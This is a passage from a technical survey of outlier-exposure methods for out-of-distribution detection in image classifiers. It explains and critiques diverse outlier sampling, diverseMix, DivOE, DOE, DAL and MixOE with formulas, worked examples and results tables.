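Selecting only the hardest outliers can fill the training set with one or two kinds, such as foxes and wolves for a dog classifier. The classifier may then still mistake a plush toy or a goat for a dog. To try to prevent this, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) group similar outliers into clusters and take the hardest one from each, a method they call diverse outlier sampling (*DOS*).

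Researchers often use the unlabelled objects in laser scans of streets as outliers, but these have a similar problem. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that most have one of a few repetitive shapes, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, and that a detector may overfit to them.

### The six-cluster experiment

Jiang and colleagues first checked whether greedy selection really favours certain kinds of outlier. They used CIFAR-100 as the known data and TI-300K as the pool. A network pretrained on shrunken ImageNet pictures computed features for the outliers, and k-means divided them into six clusters. The team then built three training sets of equal size:

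- a greedy set of the outliers that looked most like known data, following ATOM
- a uniform set with the same number from every cluster
- a biased set from a single cluster.

The greedy set contained nearly twice as many outliers from one cluster as from another. A detector trained on the biased set had a much higher FPR95 than one trained on the uniform set, and it gave more OOD images scores close to those of known images.

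These results don't quite show that greedy selection is harmful. K-means clusters can differ in size, so if one cluster holds twice as many images as another, a random sample would be just as uneven as the greedy set. The experiment took every outlier from one cluster, which is far more extreme than a two-to-one imbalance. It shows that a severe lack of variety hurts detection, much as the 2018 test with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes suggested, but it doesn't measure the effect of a mild one.

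### Measuring diversity

Jiang and colleagues define the diversity of a set S of m outliers as the average distance from each outlier to its nearest neighbour in the set:

δ(S) = (1/m) × sum over xᵢ in S of min over j ≠ i of d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here d is a distance between examples, for instance between their features. The set counts as diverse if δ(S) is at least C, a constant that sets how strict the definition is.

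A few corrupted images can raise this average a lot. *Complement Submodular Information Measures for Balanced and Robust Data Selection* (2026) tests selection methods by adding images with heavy noise, blocked-out areas or distorted contrast. These images lie far from everything else in feature space, so they look highly diverse even though they contain little useful information.

*MODE* (2025), a method for choosing ordinary training data, instead measures how well a subset covers the whole collection. For every example in the collection, it finds the most similar member of the subset, then adds up these similarities. Suppose a pool has three groups of 33 similar images, plus a single corrupted image, and a team wants to keep three images. Similarity is 1 within a group and 0 otherwise. The groups are a distance of 1 apart, and the corrupted image is a distance of 5 from every group.

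| Images kept | δ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One from each group | 1.00 | 99 |
| One from each of two groups, plus the corrupted image | 2.33 | 67 |

The set with the corrupted image ranks higher under the definition in *DOS* but lower under the coverage score. However, including a rare kind of outlier raises the coverage score only slightly, because a kind with one image in the pool can add little to the sum. A deployed classifier might still encounter that kind often.

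To compare DOS with greedy selection, Jiang and colleagues used neither score. They used the Calinski–Harabasz index, which statisticians designed to judge how well a clustering separates data. For n points in k clusters, it is

CH = [B/(k − 1)] / [W/(n − k)]

B is the sum of the squared distances from each cluster's centre to the overall centre, each weighted by the number of points in the cluster. W is the sum of the squared distances from each point to its own cluster's centre. The index is high when clusters are tight and far apart.

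By this measure, the outliers that DOS selected were much more diverse than the greedily selected ones, while their outlier-class probabilities were similar. However, the index can fall when diversity under the formal definition rises. Take four points on a line at 0, 2, 10 and 12, with the first two in one cluster and the last two in another. B is 100 and W is 4, so the index is 50, and δ is 2. If the points are instead at 0, 4, 8 and 12, they are spread more evenly over the same range, but the index falls to 8 while δ rises to 4. A high index therefore shows that the selected outliers form distinct groups, but not that they cover the pool evenly.

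### How DOS selects outliers

DOS trains a classifier with an outlier class, and selects new outliers for every training batch:

1. Draw random candidates from the pool and divide them into small groups, one for each batch.
2. Run the current network on one group, and record each candidate's features and outlier-class probability.
3. Scale each feature vector to length 1.
4. Use k-means to divide the group into as many clusters as the batch has known images, which is 64 in the main experiments.
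5. Keep the candidate with the lowest outlier-class probability in each cluster.
6. Train on the 64 known images and 64 selected outliers, then move to the next group.

Step 4 looks for the clusters C₁ to C_k and centres μ₁ to μ_k that minimise

sum over clusters i of the sum over x in Cᵢ of ‖z/‖z‖ − μᵢ‖²

where z is the feature vector of x. The algorithm assigns each candidate to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its candidates, and repeats.

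Scaling matters because k-means compares distances, which depend on the lengths of feature vectors as well as their directions. Suppose three images have features (2, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 2). The first two point in the same direction but are 8 apart. The third points in a different direction but is only 2.8 from the first, so k-means would tend to group the first with the third. After scaling to unit length, the first two coincide and the third is 1.4 away from them. Jiang and colleagues say that images with confident predictions have long feature vectors, so without scaling, k-means partly sorts images by confidence instead of content.

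The main reason for selecting per batch is to save time. Each round of k-means compares every candidate with every centre. Choosing 50,000 images from all 300,000 in TI-300K at once would take 15 billion comparisons per round. Dividing the candidates among 782 batches gives each batch about 384 candidates and 64 centres, or about 19 million comparisons per round across all batches. Selecting per batch also lets the scores come from the current network, whereas ATOM's scores can be almost a whole pass old.

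DOS enforces variety only within a batch. It doesn't check which outliers it chose for the previous batch, so every batch could contain a wolf. Clustering also doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between outliers in a batch, because two outliers on opposite sides of a cluster border can be close together.

### An example with eight candidates

Suppose a dog classifier scores eight candidates for a batch that has room for four. Each candidate has two features, so scaling its feature vector to length 1 puts it on a circle, and an angle describes its position. K-means with four centres groups the candidates into the clusters shown in the table.

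| Candidate | Angle | Cluster | Outlier-class probability | Among the four hardest | Hardest in its cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 10° | A | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| Coyote | 14° | A | 0.15 | Yes | No |
| Fox | 18° | A | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| Teddy bear | 60° | B | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Toy robot | 66° | B | 0.90 | No | No |
| Armchair | 110° | C | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| Bookshelf | 116° | C | 0.95 | No | No |
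| Beach | 170° | D | 0.90 | No | Yes |

Greedy selection picks a teddy bear and three wild relatives of the dog, and leaves out clusters C and D. DOS picks the wolf, the teddy bear, the armchair and the beach. The greedy set has a diversity of 0.23 by the formal definition, and the DOS set has 0.88.

The DOS set is easier than the greedy set, though. The push on the outlier logit, which is 1 minus the outlier-class probability, averages 0.83 for the greedy set, 0.56 for the DOS set and 0.51 for a random choice. The DOS average is lower mostly because of the beach image, which is alone in its cluster, so DOS has to take it even though the network already rejects it. DOS would also select a corrupted image that resembles nothing else, for the same reason.

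Clustering can also limit contamination. Suppose 19 of 384 candidate images show a known class and have the lowest outlier-class probabilities. Greedy selection of 64 outliers would include all 19, which is 30% of the batch. If they fall into eight clusters, DOS selects at most eight of them. Some of the benefit of DOS on a scraped pool may therefore come from training on fewer known-class images rather than from variety.

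### Which parts of DOS matter

To find out which features to cluster, Jiang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with TI-300K and changed only the input to k-means.

| Input to k-means | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 48.11 | 90.76 |
| Unscaled features | 40.53 | 91.94 |
| Features after reducing the number of dimensions | 35.20 | 92.72 |
| Features scaled to length 1 | 24.36 | 95.16 |

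Scaling lowered FPR95 by 16 points, far more than the standard deviation of 1.36 points between runs of DOS. Without scaling, clustering was no better than random sampling with the same loss, which had an FPR95 of 39.9%.

Detection became worse as the number of clusters fell, which makes sense because keeping the 64 hardest candidates from a single cluster would be greedy selection. If a group has as many clusters as candidates, DOS keeps everything and becomes random sampling. The number of candidates per cluster therefore controls the balance between difficulty and variety. Jiang and colleagues don't tune the number of clusters, because it equals the batch size. But a team that changes its batch size to save memory also changes the selection, and should adjust the size of the candidate groups to match.

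DOS also helped with the energy margin, though less than with the outlier class. It lowered FPR95 from 37.72% with random outliers to 29.43%, while the drop with the outlier class was from 39.9% to 24.4%.

### ImageNet and CLIP

For full-size photographs, Jiang and colleagues divided ImageNet-1K into ten known classes and 990 outlier classes. They trained a DenseNet-121 and tested it on images of species, scenes and textures. The table also includes ReAct, which limits unusually large values inside a trained network and needs no outliers.

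| Method | How it selects outliers | Average FPR95 (%) | Average AUROC (%) | FPR95 on iNaturalist (%) | FPR95 on textures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 31.43 | 92.95 | 20.38 | 47.30 |
| OE | Randomly | 23.78 | 96.72 | 21.10 | 14.59 |
| Outlier class | Randomly | 28.48 | 95.75 | 29.05 | 23.97 |
| NTOM | Greedily | 52.55 | 94.62 | 61.75 | 59.10 |
| DOS | Hardest in each cluster | 20.71 | 96.76 | 22.78 | 10.76 |

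The ImageNet results are better evidence about variety than the CIFAR-100 results, because ImageNet's labels made it possible to keep the known classes out of the pool. When every detector had an outlier class, the error rate was 24 points higher with greedy selection than with random sampling, and 8 points lower with DOS. The greedy detector accepted most of the iNaturalist and texture images, as one would expect if its outliers covered only part of the boundary.

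The case for DOS over plain OE is much weaker. Its FPR95 was 3 points lower but its AUROC was almost identical, and OE did slightly better on iNaturalist. The choice of clustering algorithm can eliminate this lead:

| Clustering algorithm | Average FPR95 (%) | Average AUROC (%) | Time per training step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 20.71 | 96.76 | 4.5 |
| Spherical k-means | 24.11 | 96.48 | 3.1 |
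| Agglomerative clustering | 38.39 | 95.18 | 0.05 |
| K-means++ seeding only | 48.19 | 95.13 | 2.0 |

Spherical k-means is the version in DOS with the cluster centres also scaled to length 1. This change raised FPR95 by 3.4 points, to slightly above that of plain OE. The agglomerative method, which repeatedly merges the closest clusters, and k-means++ seeding, which picks well-separated candidates as centres, both did worse than random sampling, possibly because they leave many isolated images in clusters of their own, where DOS has to select them. Two other algorithms took about 240 seconds per step, so 100 passes over the known data would have taken nearly two months.

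*Deep Active Learning in the Open World* (2024) uses clusters to choose images for people to label, and the choice of clustering algorithm made little difference there. That evidently doesn't hold for DOS, so a team should start with k-means and repeat the training run before trusting a gain of a few points.

Ten known classes also make an easy test. OE's FPR95 was 69.17% with 100 known classes in the test from *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* mentioned earlier, though the network and training recipe may explain part of the difference. The ten-class result is weak evidence of how DOS would do with hundreds of known classes.

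Jiang and colleagues also report that training with outliers improves OOD detection by CLIP, an image-text model. CLIP has already learned from a huge variety of images, so it wasn't obvious that auxiliary outliers would help. Jiang and colleagues present the result as a sign that outlier exposure is still useful for large pretrained models. This claim is broader than the claim that clustering is the best way to select the outliers.

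### Kinds of outlier that the pool lacks

Clustering can only spread the selection over what is already in the pool. TI-300K leaves out the scene types in Places and LSUN. With that pool, DOS accepted 59.6% of Places365 images, compared with 54.9% for random sampling with the same loss. With ImageNet-RC as the pool, DOS accepted only 12.7%. The missing scenes can't fully explain the difference, because DOS with TI-300K accepted only 8.2% of LSUN-resize images. Still, the choice of pool mattered far more for Places365 than the choice between DOS and random sampling.

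*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a similar gap for plain OE. Training on outliers improved detection on most of its test sets of unfamiliar classes but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look very different from natural photographs. If the outlier pool contains no digits, a better selection rule cannot supply them.

A team can add a kind of outlier it knows its dataset lacks, or create new outliers. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* generates outliers from Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern common in computer graphics. Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, attribute poor detection of unknown inputs to limited variety in collected outliers, so they mix existing outliers to increase that variety.

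### Clusters that follow style or noise

K-means groups images with similar features. If the features mostly reflect background or sharpness, one cluster may hold dark photographs and another line drawings. DOS would then choose images that vary in style but could still lack variety in content. This risk is probably greatest early in training, because DOS uses the features of the network it is training. The six-cluster experiment used a pretrained network, so its clusters are likely to reflect content better than those in the first passes of DOS.

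Style clusters could also make the classifier worse at recognising known classes in unfamiliar styles. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, OE lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes that looked different from the training data. The study didn't use clustering, but a selection that always includes a few drawings might make the classifier more likely to treat drawings as outliers.

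Another approach groups outliers by the known classes they resemble. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, described earlier, does this by balancing outliers that resemble common classes, rare classes or neither. These groups depend on the network's predictions, though, and clustering on class probabilities performed worst in the DOS ablation.

A team could adapt the method in *Streaming algorithms for robust max-min diversification* (2026) to handle isolated noise. The method selects a larger set of widely separated points than it needs, discards those whose nearest neighbour in the whole collection is unusually far away, and makes its final choice from the rest. It assumes that noise points are clearly farther from their nearest neighbours than ordinary points are. This may not hold in an outlier pool, where a photograph of a rare animal can be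 as isolated as a corrupted file, so a person should look at the images before discarding them.

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of methods that find unfamiliar objects in road scenes, notes that different methods train on different outlier datasets and that few studies examine how the choice of dataset affects detection.

A team can quickly check its clusters by making a greyscale or slightly blurred copy of each of 100 outliers, clustering the copies together with the originals, and counting how often a copy lands in the same cluster as its original. If many copies land elsewhere, the clusters partly follow style, and features from a pretrained network may work better. The team should also look at a few images from each cluster, because a cluster of dark photographs is easy to recognise by eye.

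## Widening the pool by mixing and transforming outliers

Mining and clustering can't supply a kind of outlier that the pool lacks.

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model on the reweighting of its data on which the model performs worst. In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) argue that this can even out a detector's performance across the outliers in a collection, but can't add inputs from outside the collection. Several methods therefore alter the outliers. Some blend two images, and others change an image or its features in the direction that most increases the network's confidence.

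### The bound behind diverseMix

Yao and colleagues blend pairs of outliers in a method they call diverseMix, and justify it with a bound on a detector's error. The detector h outputs 1 for known inputs and 0 for OOD inputs, and trains on M examples, some known and some outliers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that h gets wrong is at most

ê(h) + ε(h, h_aux) + sup ε(h′, h_ood) + R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)) + β

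- ê(h) is the error of h on its training examples.
- ε(h, h_aux) measures how far h still differs from h_aux, a detector with the lowest possible error on the training distribution. Successful training shrinks this term towards zero.
- sup ε(h′, h_ood) is the distribution shift error. Many detectors may be equally good on the training distribution, and h′ ranges over all of them. The term is the largest share of test inputs on which any of them disagrees with h_ood, a detector with the lowest possible error on the test data.
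- R measures how easily this type of detector can fit random labels, and the square root shrinks as M grows.
- β is four times the lowest error that any detector could reach on the test data.

More variety can reduce the distribution shift error because each new kind of outlier rules out detectors that accept it. Suppose half the test inputs are known and the rest are foxes, armchairs, beaches and handwritten digits in equal numbers. If the pool contains foxes and armchairs, a detector can be perfect in training and still accept every beach and digit, so the distribution shift error is 25%. Adding beaches lowers it to 12.5%. Selecting only the foxes raises it to 37.5%, because the detector is no longer trained to reject armchairs. In this framework, selection can help a detector learn from the pool, but can't reduce the distribution shift error below its value for the full pool.

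The theorem guarantees only that a more varied pool doesn't raise the upper limit, and lowering that limit doesn't necessarily reduce errors. Yao and colleagues also tested variety directly, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and subsets of ImageNet-RC as the pool. Detection stayed fairly stable when they kept all 1,000 categories but only 10% of the images. Every method they tested became significantly worse when they held the number of images at that level and cut the categories to as few as 100. Unlike the 2018 tests, this experiment varied the number of categories and the number of images separately, and its results support adding categories before adding images.

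### How diverseMix sets the mixing weights

For two outliers xᵢ and xⱼ, the blended outlier is

x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, with λ drawn from Beta(sᵢα, sⱼα)

Each pixel of the blend is a weighted average of the two original pixels. Ordinary mixup, an established way to enlarge a training set, draws λ from a fixed distribution. diverseMix adjusts the distribution using the network's current scores:

sᵢ = exp(Sᵢ/T) / [exp(Sᵢ/T) + exp(Sⱼ/T)]

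S is a familiarity score, such as the negative energy, and sⱼ is 1 − sᵢ. The average of λ is sᵢ, so the outlier more familiar to the network contributes more to the blend. The setting α controls how closely λ stays to that average, and the temperature T controls how much a difference in scores matters.

Yao and colleagues used α = 4 and T = 10 for CIFAR. With these settings, if a fox image scores 15 and a beach image scores 5, the fox image gets an average weight of 0.73. With T = 1, its average weight would be above 0.9999, and the blend would be almost identical to the original fox image. Consistent with this, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 5.43% at T = 1, the same as without mixing, compared with 1.92% at T = 10.

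### Whether the theorem covers blended images

Yao and colleagues apply the theorem to blends by assuming that a sufficiently even mix of two kinds of outlier belongs to neither kind. They conclude that blending adds new kinds to the pool, but their argument has several gaps.

The theorem requires every outlier to be OOD, but the assumption does not address the known classes. ImageNet-RC contains some images of CIFAR classes, and the mixing weights make them more prominent. If a dog image scores 23 and a beach image scores 5, the blend is on average 86% dog, and the network learns to be unconfident on it.

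Blending may also add the wrong kinds of outlier. An equal mix of a fox and an armchair looks like a double exposure. In the example with four kinds of OOD input, a detector could reject every double exposure and still accept all beaches and digits, leaving the distribution shift error at 25%. The theorem would still hold, because it doesn't guarantee a lower limit. Blending helps only if learning to reject double exposures also makes the network better at rejecting natural images, which none of the theorem's assumptions guarantee.

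Blending images can give the network a shortcut. An equal blend of two unrelated images with the same contrast has about 29% less contrast than either original, so the network could learn to reject low-contrast images and ignore their content.

The proof for diverseMix treats the original outliers as part of the blended pool, since λ can be 0 or 1. But with equal scores and α = 4, only about 1.5% of blends are at least 95% one image, so the network is rarely trained on an unaltered outlier. The proof also assumes fully connected networks that can approximate any function. Such networks can also fit random labels, so R may be large enough to make the bound useless. The case for diverseMix therefore depends on its experiments.

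### Results for diverseMix

The table compares ways of altering the outliers, with the energy-margin loss, ImageNet-RC as the pool and five runs per figure.

| Change to the outliers | FPR95, CIFAR-10 (%) | FPR95, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.43 | 16.30 |
| Random noise | 6.69 | 19.94 |
| Blank patches | 7.20 | 19.12 |
| Random colour changes | 4.34 | 14.47 |
| Patches pasted from another outlier (CutMix) | 6.38 | 17.07 |
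| Ordinary mixup | 4.00 | 12.56 |
| diverseMix | 1.92 | 8.51 |

On CIFAR-100, ordinary mixup accounts for nearly half of the improvement, and the adjusted weights account for the rest. A team can therefore get a useful part of the benefit from mixup alone, which requires only a very simple change to its training code.

The result for colour changes matters to the theory because recolouring a fox doesn't turn it into anything else. In the table, which follows the paper's appendix, recolouring beats no change and comes within two points of ordinary mixup on CIFAR-100. But the paper's main text gives 8.83% and 24.36%, which would mean recolouring is harmful. If the appendix is right, some of the gain from altering outliers doesn't come from new content.

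Light mixing also worked well. With α = 0.5 and equal scores, about half of the blends take at least 95% of their content from one image. FPR95 was still only 9.39% on CIFAR-100, although it rose to 3.67% on CIFAR-10.

On larger images, blending helped only with inputs far from the known classes. Yao and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes as known data and the other 800 as outliers, with the ordinary OE loss. Compared with plain OE, diverseMix lowered far-OOD FPR95 from 54.95% to 48.58% but raised near-OOD FPR95 slightly, from 59.12% to 59.81%. Yao and colleagues suggest that blended images may represent far-OOD inputs better, as one would expect of images that look like two photographs overlaid.

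The method also helped in a test on text, where it lowered average FPR95 over four test sets from 20.60% with OE to 14.27%.

### DivOE: moving outliers towards the known classes

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, alter outliers one at a time. Their method, DivOE, leaves part of each batch unchanged and moves the rest in the direction that makes the classifier more confident. It repeats this step several times for each selected image:

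x ← Π[x + a × sign(gradient of the OE loss with respect to x)]

The OE loss is high when the classifier is confident, so each step changes every pixel by a in the direction that raises confidence. The projection Π then keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. With a = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and is pushed up at every step goes to 0.52, 0.54 and then 0.55, where it stays.

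ATOM alters half of its outliers in much the same way to prepare for attackers. DivOE alters outliers to cover more of the space between the pool and the known classes, so its changes can be visible. Zhu and colleagues tried values of ε up to 0.15 and found that the pictures had visible noise but still showed the same objects.

Stronger changes aren't always better. With a large ε, results could drop to the level of plain OE, and altering the whole batch could make detection worse than plain OE. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the network needs varied outliers, not only the hardest ones. Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they designed DOS.

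DivOE can also be combined with outlier selection methods such as POEM. With Tiny ImageNet as the pool, adding DivOE to POEM lowered FPR95 from 17.81% to 15.22% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.50% to 25.05% on CIFAR-100. DivOE's gain over OE was smaller when all 1,000 ImageNet classes were known, with an FPR95 of 60.12% compared with 61.94% for OE. RecOE, which changes the detector instead of the outliers, reached 36.32% in a later comparison that reported the same figure for OE.

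Part of DivOE's gain may come from giving the outlier loss more weight. As printed, the loss adds the average over the altered outliers to the average over the unaltered ones, so with the same λ, outliers get about twice the total weight they have in OE. A team that tries DivOE can check for this by also running OE with λ doubled.

### DOE: changing the weights instead of the images

DOE, the method from the paper on implicit outlier transformation, never produces an altered image. It changes the network's weights, on the principle that this can have the same effect as changing the data. For a layer with weights W and input z,

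W(I + αA)z = W(z + αAz)

The left side applies a changed layer to the original input, and the right side applies the original layer to a changed input. For example, weights of (2, 1) turn the features (1, 3) into 5. Changing either the weights to (2.2, 1) or the features to (1.1, 3) gives 5.2.

Wang and colleagues extend this result from one layer to the whole network, so that a change in weights corresponds to a change in the original image. Their proof requires each layer's weight matrix to be invertible. A classifier that reduces 3,072 pixel values to ten logits can't have an invertible matrix in every layer, so some changes in its weights may not correspond to any possible image.

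DOE looks for the change in weights that causes the largest regret, which is the network's outlier loss minus the lowest loss that any model could reach on the same data. Subtracting the lowest loss keeps DOE from concentrating on data that no model could handle. Each training step works as follows:

1. Estimate the regret on a batch of outliers from how strongly their loss would respond to scaling all the logits up or down.
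2. Take one gradient step to find a small change in the weights that raises this estimate.
3. Train the network to do better on the outliers with the changed weights, and to classify known images correctly with the original ones.

The method assumes that the implied outliers are still OOD. The paper defends this assumption by arguing that nothing in the regret pulls them towards the known data. That defence is weak, because confident predictions raise the outlier loss, and the network is usually most confident on known images. DOE also appears to reduce accuracy somewhat. When Zhu and colleagues reran it on CIFAR-100, it classified 71.41% of known images correctly, compared with 75.41% for OE.

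The size of DOE's benefit is also uncertain. The DOE paper reports that DOE lowered FPR95 relative to OE by 7.26 points on CIFAR-10, 20.30 on CIFAR-100 and 13.97 on ImageNet. In later reruns on CIFAR-100, the improvement was much smaller, and in one of them DOE did worse than OE.

### DAL: the worst distribution within a given distance

Wang and colleagues give a bound that includes the distance between the auxiliary outliers and the real OOD inputs. They also propose DAL, a method that trains on the worst-case distribution within a set distance of the auxiliary outliers.

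The distance is the Wasserstein distance. For distributions D and D′ and a cost c(x, x′) of moving an example from x to x′, it is

W(D, D′) = inf over π of the average of c(x, x′)

Each π is a plan for how much of D to move to each part of D′, and the infimum corresponds to the plan that requires the least movement. Suppose the pool has outliers at 0 and 2 on a number line, and the real OOD inputs are at 3 and 5. An optimal plan moves each outlier by 3, so the distance is 3.

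The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the pool. A ball defined by an f-divergence, another common measure of difference between distributions, contains only reweightings of the existing outliers, so, like selection, it cannot add new ones.

If a model does well on the worst distribution in the ball, the distance term in the bound shrinks from W to max(W − ρ, 0). In the example, a radius of 1 lowers the term from 3 to 2, and a radius of 3 eliminates it. But a larger ball raises the lowest loss a model can reach, because the model has to do well on more distributions.

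Suppose the known data is at −1. The two outliers are an average distance of 2 from it, so a ball of radius 2 includes a distribution made up entirely of known data but is still too small to include the real OOD inputs. The radius limits only the average movement, so even a radius of 0.5 lets one outlier move onto the known data if the other stays where it is.

Searching over every distribution in the ball isn't practical. DAL instead searches for a change p to each outlier's features that maximises

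outlier loss − γ × (sum of the absolute values of p)

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty on movement. DAL takes ten gradient steps to find p, trains on the changed features, and then raises γ if the average movement exceeds ρ or lowers it if the movement falls short. One line of the printed algorithm mistakenly resets γ to zero every time. A team implementing it would need to correct that line to match the intended rule in the text, which keeps γ between zero and a maximum.

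DAL did well on OOD inputs close to the known classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD test data, its FPR95 was 25.45%, compared with 29.40% for OE, 29.75% for DOE and 35.11% for POEM. However, the method takes some tuning. The paper lists candidate values for five settings, giving 7,200 combinations, and training could fail when the radius and step size were both large.

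### MixOE: blending outliers with known images

Generic pools cover unfamiliar inputs especially poorly in fine-grained tasks such as telling bird species apart, where such an input is often another bird. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) built four tests from photographs of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. In each dataset, they treated 90 to 200 categories as known and held out 12 to 55 for testing.

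At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, most existing methods caught about 80% or more of the images from the other datasets. But on three of the four datasets, all of them caught less than 30% of the images from held-out categories. Training on generic outliers didn't reliably improve on the plain softmax score. This may be because, in the classifier's feature space, generic outliers surrounded the images from other datasets, while many images from held-out categories lay much closer to the known classes or even among them.

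To cover this region, MixOE blends each outlier with a known image and gives the blend a soft label, a target that divides the probability among the classes:

x̃ = λx_known + (1 − λ)x_outlier

ỹ = λy + (1 − λ)U

Here y gives the correct class a probability of 1, and U gives every class the same probability. Suppose a classifier distinguishes ten bird species, and a blend is 60% sparrow and 40% bridge. The target for "sparrow" is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.64, and the target for each of the other nine species is 0.04. If the network gives "sparrow" a probability of 0.91, the training step lowers the sparrow logit in proportion to the gap of 0.27. If the network gives it 0.50, the step raises the logit in proportion to the gap of 0.14. Confidence should therefore fall gradually as the bridge's share of the blend grows.

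MixOE can also paste a patch of one image into the other, with λ as the known image's share of the area. A patch of bridge might cover the whole sparrow, while the target for "sparrow" is still 0.64. A patch covering 70% of the picture might hide only background, leaving the sparrow in full view with a target of 0.37.

MixOE hasn't done as well outside fine-grained tasks. In Yao and colleagues' test with 200 ImageNet classes, its near-OOD FPR95 was 68.43%, compared with 59.12% for OE, although its far-OOD FPR95 was over four points lower than OE's. The soft labels may be partly responsible for the near-OOD result, because they teach the network to be fairly confident on pictures that partly resemble a known class, as many unfamiliar animals do.

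### Mixing logits

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, run the known image and the outlier through the network separately and blend their logits, with the same soft labels as MixOE:

f̃ = λf(x_known) + (1 − λ)f(x_outlier)

They also add a consistency loss, ‖f̃ − f(x̃)‖, the distance between the blended logits and the logits of the blended image. It discourages the network from changing its output abruptly between the two images.

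Logit mixing directly affects the network's confidence on known images. Suppose a sparrow photograph has a logit of 6 for "sparrow" and 0 for the other nine species, and a bridge photograph has a logit of 0 for all ten. With λ = 0.6, the blended logit for "sparrow" is 3.6, which gives it a probability of 0.80. The target is 0.64, so the loss lowers the sparrow photograph's own logit, even though the network classified it correctly.

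The experiments used the bird, aircraft and butterfly datasets, with a filtered collection of web images as the pool. In the table, λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Method | FPR95, birds (%) | Accuracy, birds (%) | FPR95, aircraft (%) | Accuracy, aircraft (%) | FPR95, butterflies (%) | Accuracy, butterflies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 3.50 | 84.88 | 1.22 | 88.72 | 1.43 | 88.54 |
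| MixOE with consistency loss | 0.37 | 79.63 | 0.52 | 89.24 | 1.56 | 87.63 |
| Logit mixing | 12.75 | 82.75 | 5.90 | 85.76 | 3.52 | 89.06 |
| Logit mixing with consistency loss | 0.83 | 81.50 | 0.00 | 89.24 | 1.04 | 87.63 |

Logit mixing alone was worse than MixOE at detection on all three datasets. The consistency loss produced the improvement, and it helped MixOE nearly as much. It also lowered MixOE's accuracy on birds by five points. Shinohara and colleagues think this happens because the consistency loss shrinks the logits and blurs the differences between the known classes.

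These error rates are surprisingly low for held-out categories. On at least two of the three datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that existing methods missed over 70% of images from held-out categories. The aircraft figures also move in steps of about 0.17 points, which suggests a test set of under 600 images, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The consistency loss looks promising, but the test is worth repeating on categories that a team has held out itself.

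### Costs, failures and results

| Method | What it alters | Extra work in training | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| diverseMix | Pixels of two outliers | One pass to score the outliers | Blends are easy double exposures, or mostly show a leftover known-class image |
| DivOE | Pixels of one outlier | Several gradient steps through the whole network for part of each batch | Strong changes add noise without making the outlier more useful |
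| DOE | Weights, and so implicitly the data | One gradient step to find the change in weights | The implied data matches no real input, or resembles known data |
| DAL | Features, to reach the worst nearby distribution | Ten gradient steps, but only through the final classifier | A large radius moves outliers onto known classes |
| MixOE | Pixels of a known image and an outlier | Almost none | The soft label doesn't match what the blend shows |
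| Logit mixing | Logits of a known image and an outlier | Almost none, or one more pass for the consistency loss | Smaller logits reduce accuracy on known classes |

No single study compares all six methods, so the next table gives FPR95 from three studies that used different outlier pools. Zhu and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet, Yao and colleagues used ImageNet-RC, and the study that introduced DAL used Tiny Images. The figures are comparable only within a column.

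| Method | Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (%) | Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-100 (%) | Yao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (%) | Yao and colleagues, CIFAR-100 (%) | Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (%) | Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 13.76 | 27.67 | 9.66 | 19.54 | 4.67 | 43.14 |
| MixOE | 13.57 | 35.26 | 14.54 | 27.71 | – | – |
| DivOE | 11.66 | 24.80 | 11.41 | 18.91 | – | – |
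| DOE | 7.39 | 30.69 | – | – | 3.97 | 40.95 |
| DAL | – | – | – | – | 2.68 | 29.68 |
| diverseMix | – | – | 1.92 | 8.51 | – | – |

Each new method compared most favorably with OE in its own paper. DivOE beat OE by about two points on CIFAR-10 in the first study but lost by a similar margin in the second, where the OE figure matches the one in the POEM paper. The lead of diverseMix over OE also overstates the benefit of blending, because the energy-margin loss already scored 5.43% and 16.30% without it.

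Combining two kinds of change may work better than either alone. When Zhu and colleagues added DivOE to DOE, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 30.69% to 20.26%, although accuracy stayed about four points below OE's.

For a team with a broad but imperfect pool, ordinary mixup between outliers is the easiest experiment to run, as long as the team cleans the pool first and keeps some unaltered outliers in each batch. Before a full training run, the team can pass a few hundred blends through the current network. If nearly all of them already get low confidence, the network will learn little from them. A person should also check the blends with the highest confidence for known classes.

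## Comparing the selection methods by accuracy and cost

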